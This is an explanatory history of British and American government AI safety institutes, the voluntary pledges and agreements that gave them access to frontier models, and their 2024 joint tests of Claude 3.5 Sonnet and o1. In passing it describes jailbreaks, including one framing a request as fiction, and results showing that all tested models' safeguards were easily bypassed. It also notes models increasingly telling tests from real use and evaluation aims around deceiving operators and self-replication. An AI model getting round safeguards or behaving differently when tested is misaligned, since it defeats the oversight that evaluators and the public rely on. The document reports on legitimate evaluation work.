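# Government AI safety institutes and their testing agreements with frontier AI developers

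## Contacts and pledges before the first institutes (to summer 2023)

A government AI safety institute is a public body that tests the most capable artificial intelligence models and advises ministers, other agencies and often the developers on the results. Britain founded the first, the AI Safety Institute, in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and took the name CAISSI in autumn 2026. Much of the testing depends on agreements that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind sign voluntarily. Those agreements grew out of a few months of meetings and public promises in 2023, before any institute existed.

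### Models, tests and safeguards

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines frontier models more narrowly, as foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Foundation models learn from very broad data, and people can adapt them to many tasks. The paper's examples of dangerous capabilities include helping a non-expert make a biological weapon and evading human control.

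The "could" in that definition matters, because nobody can reliably say beforehand which models will qualify. Developers usually start by training a language model to predict the next word or word fragment in a text. Its other skills emerge from this training, and a dangerous one may go unnoticed. Anderljung and colleagues admitted that their definition was too imprecise for a regulator to use, and suggested starting with models that take a very large amount of computing power to train. The boundary is no more precise three years later. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) sets no threshold for computing power and lets the boundary move with the technology.

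An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. In the UK Government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the policy paper that set out the new body's purpose, ministers wanted evaluations of four things:

- skills that would help an attacker, for instance in hacking, biology or chemistry
- effects on society, such as bias and manipulation
- the strength of a system's own protections
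- abilities that might lead to a loss of human control, such as deceiving operators or self-replicating

Red-teaming is less scripted. Testers try to make a model or its protections fail, as a real attacker would, and change tactics as they learn.

Those protections, called safeguards, are training that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, filters on its inputs and outputs, and monitoring of how people use it. A jailbreak is a way of getting past them, such as presenting a forbidden request as a scene in a novel. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests. The British government said that the safeguards of 2023 could not stop a determined person from misusing a model.

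So tests of safeguards and tests of capabilities measure different things. Someone who tests only the finished product, which refuses some requests, may learn little about what the model could do for a user who has broken the safeguards or a thief who has stolen the weights (the numerical parameters that make up the model). To find out, a tester may need a version with the safeguards switched off. "Access to a model" can therefore mean anything from an ordinary customer account to the weights themselves.

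Developers already test their own models, so it is not obvious why a government should test them too. British ministers gave several reasons in 2023. They said that companies followed no common standard of quality, and that most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the companies that had built them, under commercial pressure, with no way for outsiders to verify the results. They also argued that some tests, such as checking whether a model's advice on a weapon would work, may require classified knowledge. This last argument looks the strongest, because it holds even if every developer is honest and competent. Independent private auditors could in principle address the other concerns.

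The case for testing before release is that a release can be hard to undo, while earlier results can still change the product. If a developer publishes a model's weights, for example, nobody can recall the copies. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025, after pre-deployment testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices to develop biological weapons. The report also warns that such testing has become harder to do reliably because models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous capability could go undetected. British ministers had acknowledged from the start that evaluations might not find the limits of what a system can do.

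They also said that the institute was "not a regulator", would not declare any system safe, and would take no responsibility for release decisions. A safety institute that finds something alarming can tell the developer, ministers and, if the terms of access allow it, the public. It cannot stop a release itself. That requires a body with the power to keep a product off the market, as licensing authorities have for medicines.

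### Pledges, agreements, orders and laws

Four kinds of instrument recur in the history of government testing, and they differ a good deal in force.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Public pledge | The companies that make it, by their word alone | Criticism and embarrassment; no penalty |
| Written voluntary agreement | The developer and the government body that sign it, on the terms they choose | Usually no more than a quarrel or the end of the arrangement; no law obliges the developer to make or keep it |
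| Executive order (United States) | Federal agencies; companies only where the president already has legal power over them | Officials answer to the president; a company faces a penalty only if an existing law provides one |
| Statute | Everyone within its terms, willing or not | Whatever the law lays down, such as fines or court orders |

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that voluntary measures let companies try different ways of meeting a goal and can work across countries with very different legal systems. But companies face no penalty for ignoring these measures, and often nobody checks whether they comply. Companies can also take credit for a promise without changing what they do.

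Voluntary commitments can outlast mandatory rules. Wang and colleagues class President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI as mandatory, but his successor, Donald Trump, rescinded it and left in place the voluntary commitments that Biden's White House had obtained from companies. Trump later adopted a voluntary approach himself, with a September 2026 accord that he called morally binding. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

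### Two meetings and a taskforce, April to June 2023

Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, described the release of ChatGPT as "a Sputnik moment for humanity". Her government's first response was fairly relaxed. In March 2023 it chose to divide responsibility for AI among existing regulators rather than create a new body, according to Reuters' *UK to work with AI firms to ensure society benefits* (2023).

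On 24 April 2023 the UK government created the Foundation Model Taskforce, modelled on the country's COVID-19 vaccine taskforce, with an initial £100 million for infrastructure and procurement. In the government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, ministers said they wanted it to build "sovereign" national capabilities, spread the technology through the economy and run pilots in public services within six months. It was not set up with testing in mind, and ministers presented safety and reliability largely as conditions for public trust, and so for adoption.

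Ten days later, on 4 May, Vice President Kamala Harris and senior officials met the heads of four American companies at the White House: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google. Biden dropped in and told them that AI "has enormous potential and enormous danger", according to MeriTalk's *White House Convenes Tech CEOs, Scolds on AI Responsibility*. The White House (2023) readout lists the importance of being able to "evaluate, verify, and validate" AI systems among the topics discussed, but does not specify who would evaluate them. The executives agreed that more safeguards were needed and committed to further talks.

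Prime Minister Rishi Sunak held a similar meeting in Downing Street on 24 May with Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Their joint statement, the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), covers risks from disinformation to "existential threats" and voluntary measures the companies were considering. The three executives agreed to work closely with the taskforce, but the statement contains no promise of access to models.

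On 12 June, Sunak announced in *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023) that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had committed to give "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes". This was the earliest of the 2023 pledges to offer a government access to the models themselves, but its wording was very loose. "Early" suggests access before public release, while "priority" could mean only being served first once a product is already on sale. Sunak named no models or dates. He did not say whether testers would get an ordinary account, a version without safeguards or deeper access, or what would happen if they found a danger. The stated purpose was to "help build better evaluations", which is research into methods and falls well short of vetting each new release. A week later, it was still unclear what the companies had pledged to share, according to The Next Web's *UK’s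 ‘early access’ to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023).

By then the taskforce had shifted its focus towards safety. On 18 June the government appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor and co-author of an annual report on the state of AI, as its chair. The announcement, the UK Government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, made safety research central to the taskforce's work in the coming months, ahead of an international summit that Britain would host later in the year. It also repeated the access promise, this time as one made specifically to the taskforce. Hogarth agreed to measures against conflicts of interest, including selling his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them. The taskforce now had funding and a chair, but the access it had been promised was still undefined.

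### The White House commitments of July 2023

The American government sought broader pledges. On 21 July, Biden brought seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) to the White House to announce eight voluntary commitments. The first concerned testing, and the others included watermarks on AI-made images and research on bias.

In the full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies commit to "internal and external red-teaming" and to a detailed testing regime that includes "drawing on independent domain experts". They would pay particular attention to:

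- biological, chemical and radiological risks
- hacking
- the effects of giving models tools, including control of physical systems
- the ability of a model to copy itself
- societal risks such as discrimination

The companies would also publish reports on significant new releases, including the results of safety evaluations. They would publish results on dangerous capabilities only as far as was responsible.

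The US pledge is much more specific than the June promise to Britain, which offered access to models but no agreed programme of tests. It sets out a programme of tests but gives the government no defined part in it, and no clause gives a government agency access to a model. The companies could pick anyone as the independent experts. They promised to "work toward" sharing information with governments about dangerous capabilities, and to engage with them "as appropriate".

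The commitments also applied to fewer models than the announcement suggested. They covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the examples given of that frontier included OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. A company could therefore build a model as strong as GPT-4 without having to red-team it under the pledge. Eight more companies joined in September. The version they signed, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), instead covered models more powerful than the company's own best. That threshold was better suited to firms some way behind the leaders, whose next models might otherwise never have been covered. Neither version names anyone to decide what "overall more powerful" means.

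The White House fact sheet *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) describes testing of systems "before their release", carried out "in part by independent experts", but the red-teaming clause itself requires a regime "for all major public releases" and sets no date or minimum period. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, written by Ee and O'Brien for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, notes that a model may keep changing during training, so experts who test an early version may not have tested the one the public gets. It also notes that the companies had not explained how red-team results would affect a decision to release. Nothing required a company to delay a release after a bad result, or even to brief its senior managers on the results before they decided.

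Few people at the time considered the commitments a complete system. The White House called them "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and the companies intended them to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, welcomed them in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) but said "that step must lead towards future binding regulations". Some advocates of regulation were more sceptical, and O'Brien and Miller reported a warning that many technology companies had a history of failing to keep such promises.

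Anderljung and colleagues argued more fully for going further that same month. Their group included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, writing as individuals. They considered self-regulation an important start but unlikely to be enough, and wanted safety standards, a duty on developers to report to regulators, and enforcement. One option was to require a licence to deploy a frontier model, or possibly even to develop one. They also warned that heavy rules could stifle innovation and that nobody yet had a definition of a frontier model suitable for a statute.

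Public evidence suggests that the doubts about compliance were partly justified. Wang and colleagues broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies (Apple had joined in July 2024) on what each had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The scores measure disclosure, so a company that kept its commitments without publishing evidence would score badly. The commitments' vague wording also made scoring difficult, and the two scorers initially agreed on only about three-quarters of their judgements. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with government, which they received for memoranda of understanding that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models directly.

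## The Bletchley summit, the first two institutes and the dispute over access (autumn 2023 to summer 2024)

In the autumn of 2023 the American and British governments both went beyond the summer's pledges. Biden used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require companies to report on their largest models. Sunak hosted governments and companies at Bletchley Park and founded a government institute to test models.

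### Executive Order 14110 and the duty to report

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 imposed a legal duty on frontier developers, which none of the July commitments had done. The duty applied to "dual-use foundation models", defined in the order as models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health (Federal Register, 2023). The order's examples were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and escaping human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards.

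Nobody can apply that definition to a model that is still in training, so the order also set interim numerical thresholds. Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the duty covered any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters also had to report them, starting at a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second. Running at full capacity, a cluster of that size would need 10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach the general model threshold. Real training runs would take longer because they fall well short of the theoretical maximum.

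Developers had to tell the government about:

- their current and planned training runs, and how they protected these from attack
- who owned and held the weights, and how they guarded them
- the results of red-teaming, and what they had done to improve safety

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency, had 270 days to write guidance on red-teaming. Until then, companies had to report the results of "any" tests they had conducted on matters such as biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and self-replication, so a company that had run no such tests had no results to report. The section entitled officials to information about models but did not let them test the models themselves.

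The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, which lets a president collect information to assess whether American industry can support national defence. In a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024), the Commerce Department reasoned that makers of military vehicles, surveillance equipment and security software were building AI into their products, so the government needed to know which models existed, how reliable they were and whether an enemy could sabotage them. It also needed to prepare for adversaries who used the same models. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, called this an overreach and argued that earlier presidents had used the Act for tangible supply and production crises. The Act's broadly worded power to gather information helps the government's case, but the objection has some force for requirements such as self-replication tests, which are only loosely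 connected with the supply of military goods.

On 26 January 2024, Commerce sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified, and in September it proposed making the reports quarterly. It estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that the threshold for models lay above "all or virtually all models in use". The duty was therefore aimed mostly at the next generation of models, but it ended before much of that generation appeared. Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records.

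### What the companies endorsed at Bletchley

The Bletchley summit took place on 1 and 2 November 2023. Its best-known product was a general declaration on AI safety, supported by 28 countries, including the United States and China. The statement on testing came from a smaller session on the second day, without China. The European Union and ten countries took part (Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States). The participating companies were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI.

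The text, published as the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), is a "chair's statement", in which Britain, as host, recorded what the participants had accepted. The participants "recognised the importance" of working together on tests of the next generation of models, and "acknowledged" that the risks of new models must be rigorously assessed before and after deployment. Developers accepted a responsibility to devise and conduct safety tests. The governments went further and planned to invest in public testing capacity, work towards shared methods, and share results with other countries where a model would be deployed. The statement does not oblige any company to give a government a model, wait for test results or act on them.

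The statement is also weaker for Britain than for the United States. Governments recognised a role in "seeing that external evaluations are undertaken" for frontier models "developed within their countries". Most of the companies were American, so on this wording the US government was responsible for arranging tests of OpenAI's, Anthropic's or Meta's models. Britain could rely only on a proviso that governments remain responsible for protecting their citizens wherever a model is deployed. The wording also does not require governments to conduct the tests themselves, so they could leave them to a private auditor.

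Sunak described the outcome in much stronger terms. In the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, he announced a "historic agreement" under which governments and companies would test models together before and after release. His reason was that companies should not "mark their own homework". According to the technology news site UKTN (2023), he also said that the companies at the summit had granted Britain "privileged access". UKTN noted that it was unclear whether the arrangement was voluntary or binding.

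Careful readers took Sunak at his word. In *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, written for the Institute for Government, a think tank, Gill listed among the summit's achievements an agreement "for developers to submit their models to testing". *AI safety risk testing regime agreed at safety summit*, a bulletin from the law firm Pinsent Masons, reported that government officials would examine the companies' models. The summit statement supports neither reading, and the difference between the statement and Sunak's speech caused much of the dispute the following spring.

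### Two institutes without legal powers

Britain's AI Safety Institute opened on 2 November. It was the previous spring's taskforce under a new name, still chaired by Hogarth and part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The taskforce's other work, on AI in public services and national capability, stayed with the department's policy staff. In the founding paper, the UK Government gave the institute three functions: evaluating advanced systems, doing basic safety research, and passing information between companies, governments and the public. Its most urgent job was to have tests ready for the models due in 2024.

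The institute was well funded but initially short of staff. On top of the taskforce's initial £100 million, ministers promised to continue its 2024–25 budget every year until the end of the decade, as long as the institute still needed it. It also had priority access to Isambard-AI, a new supercomputer in Bristol. When Hogarth arrived in June 2023, the department employed one AI researcher. By May 2024 AISI had more than 30 technical researchers, as Hogarth wrote in the UK AI Safety Institute's *Our fourth progress report* (2024). Its advisory board included Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist, and the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

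AISI had no right to access the models it had to test. Ministers admitted in the founding paper that its work would "depend on access to frontier AI systems". The companies had promised the taskforce access in June 2023, but ministers said only that they would "seek" the same access for the institute.

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the American institute at Sunak's summit, a day before AISI's launch. A British academic called the timing "insensitive" in Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023), though a British official said the Americans had given notice months earlier. The new institute was part of NIST and had little money. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) put AISI's budget at about ten times the American one and described the US institute's offices as mouldy. The US institute also had no statutory basis.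 A bill that four senators introduced in the spring of 2024 would have established it formally, but with a mandate to develop evaluations and voluntary standards, according to a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit.

In the weeks after the June promise, British officials asked the companies for the weights of their models, TIME reported. The companies refused because the weights were their most valuable property and because, if one government obtained them, others would want them too, including undemocratic ones. The officials soon realized that a chat interface was enough for the tests they had in mind, so they dropped the request and conceded privately that it had been a mistake.

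Another worry was that the developer's staff could watch testers chatting with a model on the developer's computers. Some researchers feared that a company might then adjust a model to hide unsafe behaviour and pass. As a compromise, the companies would keep no logs of AISI's tests and would not make individual testers identify themselves. In return, the testers would use stand-ins instead of typing classified information into the models. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, explained that a model able to give detailed advice on a harmless virus can do the same for a dangerous one.

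That seems reasonable for laboratory skills that both viruses require, but less so for anything specific to the dangerous one. The compromise also weakened the argument that governments should test models because they hold classified knowledge. Testers could still use that knowledge to choose stand-ins and judge the model's answers, but they could not ask the model about it directly.

### A memorandum and the first published results

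Raimondo and Donelan signed a memorandum of understanding between the two institutes on 1 April 2024. The institutes would develop a common approach to testing, share information about the capabilities and risks of models, and look into exchanging staff. They also intended to carry out at least one joint test on a "publicly accessible model", according to the UK government's *UK & United States announce partnership on science of AI safety* (2024). Such a test needs no company's permission. The memorandum did not give either institute access to unreleased models.

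AISI published its first results on 20 May, on the eve of the next summit, in Seoul. They too came from models that were already public. Its researchers had tested five large language models in April and hid their identities behind the names Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. The UK AI Safety Institute's *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* (2024) reported on four areas:

| Area | What AISI tested | Headline finding |
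|---|---|---|
| Chemistry and biology | More than 600 private questions written by experts | Models performed at a level similar to people with PhD-level training |
| Cyber security | Hacking challenges of differing difficulty | Several models completed simple challenges meant for high-school students but struggled with those for university students |
| Agents (models that carry out a series of actions) | Tasks such as simple software engineering | Two models completed short tasks; they could not plan and carry out the steps of more complex ones |
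| Safeguards | Basic jailbreaks | All five were "highly vulnerable", and some gave harmful answers without any dedicated attempt to get round their safeguards |

The chemistry and biology result is easy to overstate, because a model that answers questions like a trained scientist may still be of little help to someone working in a laboratory. Hogarth also noted that the same knowledge has good uses as well as harmful ones. The safeguards result was more telling, since AISI got past the protections of every model it tested without much effort. But because AISI did not name the models, customers could not tell which had the weakest protections, and developers did not have to answer for their own.

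AISI also released Inspect, the software it used to run its tests, for anyone to use for free, so outsiders could build tests in the same way. They still could not see AISI's questions or tell which products its scores referred to.

### The dispute of spring 2024

The companies were the first to complain. In February 2024 the Financial Times reported that developers wanted to know how long AISI's tests would take and what would happen if it found a fault (summarised in Gale, 2024, *AI firms 'want clarity from UK over tests'*). People close to the companies stressed that no law required the companies to change or delay a product because of AISI's findings. Hogarth replied that the companies had "agreed that governments should test their models before they are released". A government spokesperson added that ministers "would expect" developers to deal with any risks before launch.

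In April 2024, Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had failed to share models with AISI before release and that only Google DeepMind had done so, according to the Center for AI Safety's summary of the article. Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful model available to the public, without giving AISI time to test it. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, told Politico that "pre-deployment testing is a nice idea but very difficult to implement" and that the company was working with AISI on how to do it. Meta objected that an American company should answer to American rules, and its head of global affairs, Nick Clegg, told Politico that its main relationship was with the US institute. Others in the industry worried about leaks of intellectual property and delays to their releases.

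A commenter on an internet forum reported hearing privately from people at AISI and at either OpenAI or Anthropic that the Politico story was very wrong and that Google DeepMind was not the only company sharing models early. Those people could not say more because information about unreleased models was secret.

The companies had not broken a written promise, since the Bletchley statement contained none, but an unwritten promise is harder to rule out. TIME reported that Sunak got Altman, Amodei and Hassabis to agree to access before release when they met in May 2023, but nobody has published the words they used. Meta was not at that meeting, so the case against it rests on Bletchley alone. Readers of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter debated this in the comments. Some thought the companies had probably violated the spirit of a handshake agreement, because they did not deny its existence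 when reporters asked. Others suspected that the summit session was the only basis for the claim, and the newsletter's editors reworded their opening paragraph to describe the evidence more clearly. The companies benefited from the vagueness, since they had appeared beside a prime minister who announced an agreement on testing and there is little sign that they corrected him.

The limited record of actual tests mostly fits Politico's story. In May 2024 Hogarth wrote that AISI had tested one frontier model before deployment and that there had been "real engagement" from leading companies. Three people later told TIME that AISI had tested Google's Gemini Ultra before its release, and two of them said the test found no significant new risks. This may well be the test Hogarth meant. The other early tests that TIME names, of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, were of models released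 after Politico's report. There is therefore good evidence of one pre-release test by the spring of 2024, on a model from Google, the company Politico had singled out as cooperative. Private accounts suggest there may have been more, but they don't name a model or give a date.

Clark's objection did not last. By 2026 he was calling third-party testing "a really important part of the AI ecosystem", according to CEPA, a Washington think tank.

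### The Ada Lovelace Institute's critique

Three days before AISI published its results, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, argued in *Safety first?* (2024) that even full access would not have been enough. The paper drew on conversations with dozens of people who worked on evaluations or on safety in other industries. It accepted that evaluations are useful for exploring what a model can do, but argued that they cannot establish whether a product is safe.

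Part of its case was technical. A developer can train a model on the test questions or choose tests that suit it. A small change to a product can also alter its behaviour unpredictably or undo its safety features. Like Ee and O'Brien the year before, the institute worried that testers and the public might get different versions of a model, a problem it called "bait-and-switch". It also argued that safety depends on where and how people use a system, so testing GPT-4 in isolation reveals little about the risks of an app built on it for a particular group of users.

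The Ada Lovelace Institute's other points concerned AISI's limited powers. AISI usually accessed models through the interface that developers offer to programmers, and could not inspect the training data. Companies could withhold even this limited access. On this point the institute cited the reports that three of the four main developers had failed to give early access, so its count does not independently confirm those reports. AISI also could not block a release, as a medicines regulator can by refusing approval. The institute wanted Parliament to give AISI and other regulators powers to compel access to models, training data and documents, and to block releases. It expected the whole system to cost more than £100 million a year, perhaps paid for by a levy on the industry.

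AISI conceded much of this. Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* noted that AISI's results did not label any system "safe" or "unsafe". Hogarth wrote that many risks "won't be inherent to the model" and would come from its use in a given setting, and he announced a programme on society's resilience to them. AISI kept its chemistry and biology questions private, which made it harder for a developer to train a model on them. It had no comparable remedy for the bait-and-switch problem. Irving later said that the science of evaluation was not strong enough to rule out all risks, and that some necessary experiments could be done only inside the companies, at least with the access AISI then had.

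The government's reply on legal powers was that a state must understand what models can do before it can regulate them, as Sunak argued at Bletchley. Hogarth also warned that premature or excessively broad rules could damage innovation. AISI's staff saw their work as building that understanding inside government. The Ada Lovelace Institute thought this order was backwards, since regulators in other industries can insist on good evidence only because they have the power to refuse approval.

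Its claim that evaluations are "meaningless" without a power to block releases goes too far. AISI needed no such power to find that basic jailbreaks worked on all five models, and that finding was useful to anyone drafting a law or deciding whether to buy a model. The institute's position also contains a tension. If tests cannot show whether a model is safe, a regulator with a veto would have little to base a decision on. Its solution was to have AISI work with sector regulators on products in actual use, which would help with a medical chatbot, for instance, but less with a general model that millions of people use for purposes nobody has listed in advance.

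The institute's position on access was easier to defend. Irving acknowledged that AISI had to stay on good terms with the companies, and that this was hard to avoid in "a purely voluntary regime". The US institute could not compel them either, but it obtained access through written agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. Britain seemed about to legislate instead. The Labour Party won that summer's general election after promising "binding regulation" of the few companies building the most powerful models, but by January 2025 no such bill had appeared in Parliament.

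## The first formal agreements and joint tests (August to December 2024)

After the Bletchley summit, neither the US nor the British government had a written promise of access from any company. On 29 August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute announced that it had written promises from OpenAI and Anthropic. By the end of the year, it and Britain's AISI had published the results of joint tests of a new model from each company.

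### What the companies signed

Each agreement was a memorandum of understanding, which records what two parties intend to do without legally binding them. *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, published by NIST, the institute's parent agency, outlined the terms. The institute would receive access to "major new models" from each company before and after their public release, and would work with the companies on ways to measure capabilities and risks and to reduce those risks. It also planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies, in close collaboration with the UK's AISI. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* reported that the institute called the agreements "first-of-their-kind" partnerships between government and industry.

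But NIST left open most of the questions that companies and British officials had argued about that spring. It did not define "major" or say how long the testers would have, whether they would get a version without safeguards, or what would happen if they found something serious. It claimed no power to delay a release and did not promise to publish results. The Congressional Research Service later pointed out that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about testing and did not cover every frontier company.

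Neither the institute nor the companies appear to have published the agreements' texts, so outsiders know them only through the announcement and the signatories' remarks. The original wording is now out of date, since the Commerce Department said in May 2026 that it had renegotiated both agreements, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Later arrangements have been no easier to inspect. The non-profit Protect Democracy sued for records of the government's 2026 testing framework and received 132 pages that disclosed very little, according to Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government then declined to hand over key documents.

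The companies had their own reasons to sign. Anthropic's Jack Clark said the institute's expertise would help the company find and reduce risks before a model was in wide use, and OpenAI's Jason Kwon hoped the rest of the world would build on the arrangement. Sam Altman added that it was "important that this happens at the national level". Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, read this as a dig at California. On the day of the announcement, the state's Senate approved SB 1047, a bill on frontier models that, unlike a memorandum with a federal agency, carried penalties. OpenAI had written to lawmakers with concerns about the bill. Altman's argument still has some merit, because a company that sells one model nationwide has good reason to prefer one set of tests to fifty.

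### How the institutes ran the tests

The two institutes had access to each model for "a limited period" before its release and did not say how many days. They ran separate tests and helped each other interpret the results. According to their report on Anthropic's model (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024), staff first tried draft tests on practice tasks and checked the results for anything that might have held the model back. They corrected prompts and software where necessary before running the full tests. Without this preparation, a model can look weaker than it is, because confusing instructions and faulty tools cause failures unrelated to ability, and real users have months to find better ways of working with the model.

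In many of the tests, the model acted as an agent. The testers' software sent it a description of the task and the tools it could use. The model replied with a proposed action, such as a command to type. The software carried out the action on a virtual computer, sent back the result and prompted the model for the next one. This repeated until the model finished the task or reached its step limit.

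The institutes also tested older, publicly available models on the same tasks. The comparison matters because a dangerous skill in a new model adds less risk if available models already have it. The table gives the main scores, with the best comparison model's score in brackets.

| Task set and tester | What the score measures | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, November | OpenAI o1, December |
|---|---|---|---|
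| Cybench, 40 public hacking challenges (US institute) | Share solved at least once in ten attempts | 32.5% (35%) | 45% (35%) |
| Hacking challenges at "technical non-expert" level (AISI) | Share solved at least once in ten attempts | 90% (82%) | 79% (90%) |
| Hacking challenges at "cybersecurity apprentice" level (AISI) | Share solved at least once in ten attempts | 36% (29%) | 36% (46%) |
| MLAgentBench, nine machine-learning tasks (US institute) | Average improvement to another AI model; 100% matches the best human result | 57% (48%) | 48% (49%) |
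| Software engineering (AISI) | Average success per attempt | 66% (64%) | 50% (67%) |
| General reasoning (AISI) | Average success per attempt | 47% (35%) | 57% (58%) |

These scores are from late 2024, and current models are far more capable. The two columns are also hard to compare, because a difference of eight or ten points can come from the test alone. The institutes tested the upgraded Sonnet twice, the second time as a comparison model in December. Its MLAgentBench score fell from 57% to 49% after the US institute changed the limits on each attempt. Its score on AISI's apprentice challenges rose from 36% to 46%, but AISI counted 14 challenges at that level in November and 13 in December.

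### The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Anthropic released the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October 2024, and its *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* confirmed the joint test. The institutes gave Anthropic their initial findings before the release and published their results on 19 November, four weeks after it. They compared the model with the previous version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview.

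The upgrade made little measurable difference in hacking. On AISI's 14 apprentice-level challenges, which correspond to one to three years of professional experience, the new model led by one challenge, solving five (36%) against four (29%). On Cybench, it solved 13 of the 40 challenges, and the best comparison model solved 14.

AISI also tested the model with human help, which is closer to how a real attacker might use it. Testers gave the model hints or corrected its course on three challenges it had failed, to find out how much help it needed. In one, the model identified what was on a network and drew up a correct plan, but could not carry it out even with help. In another, it failed even after testers gave it the right strategy and part of the code. For these tasks, at least, a little human guidance was not enough for the model to succeed.

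The biology tests used LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. The US institute chose five of LAB-Bench's eight categories, 1,166 questions in all, and compared the model with PhD-level scientists. Without tools, the model did significantly worse than the scientists in every category except reading data from tables. The institute then gave the models ordinary biology software for the two categories in which the scientists had also had tools. With this software, the new Sonnet slightly outperformed the scientists on questions about DNA and protein sequences, where it had done significantly worse without tools.

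These results do not show that the model could help someone build a weapon, because the questions concerned ordinary research. US AISI and UK AISI noted that the questions did not cover knowledge specific to biological weapons. They wanted future studies to have people do laboratory tasks with and without a model's help. AISI ran its own biology tests but did not publish the findings, so outsiders know least about the most sensitive part of the exercise.

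The software tests addressed the risk that a model might speed up the development of other AI systems, including harmful ones. In one MLAgentBench task, the agent had to train a program to identify sea creatures in underwater photographs. The new Sonnet had the highest average score, but the US institute found no statistically significant improvement over the older version.

The clearest result was that the model's safeguards could be bypassed. The US institute used publicly available jailbreaks to get the model to answer most of the harmful requests it tried. AISI found that attacks it had prepared for the older Sonnet worked unchanged on the new one, and judged that the safeguards "would not reliably prevent determined actors" from getting harmful answers. Both institutes said that other companies' models had the same weakness. AISI's safeguard tests from 2025 on were much more demanding.

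The institutes warned that the findings were preliminary and partial, and that nobody should take them as a sign that the model was "safe or appropriate for release". They had tuned their agent software mainly for the two versions of Sonnet, which could make rival models look worse. They had also spent far less on each task than a human expert would cost, so a user with more money and patience might get better results.

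### OpenAI's o1

OpenAI released o1 on 5 December 2024. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024), which describes the model and the company's own safety tests, mentions the evaluations by the two governments' institutes but adds that they are "not included in this report". The results came out 13 days after the release, in NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* and a longer technical report.

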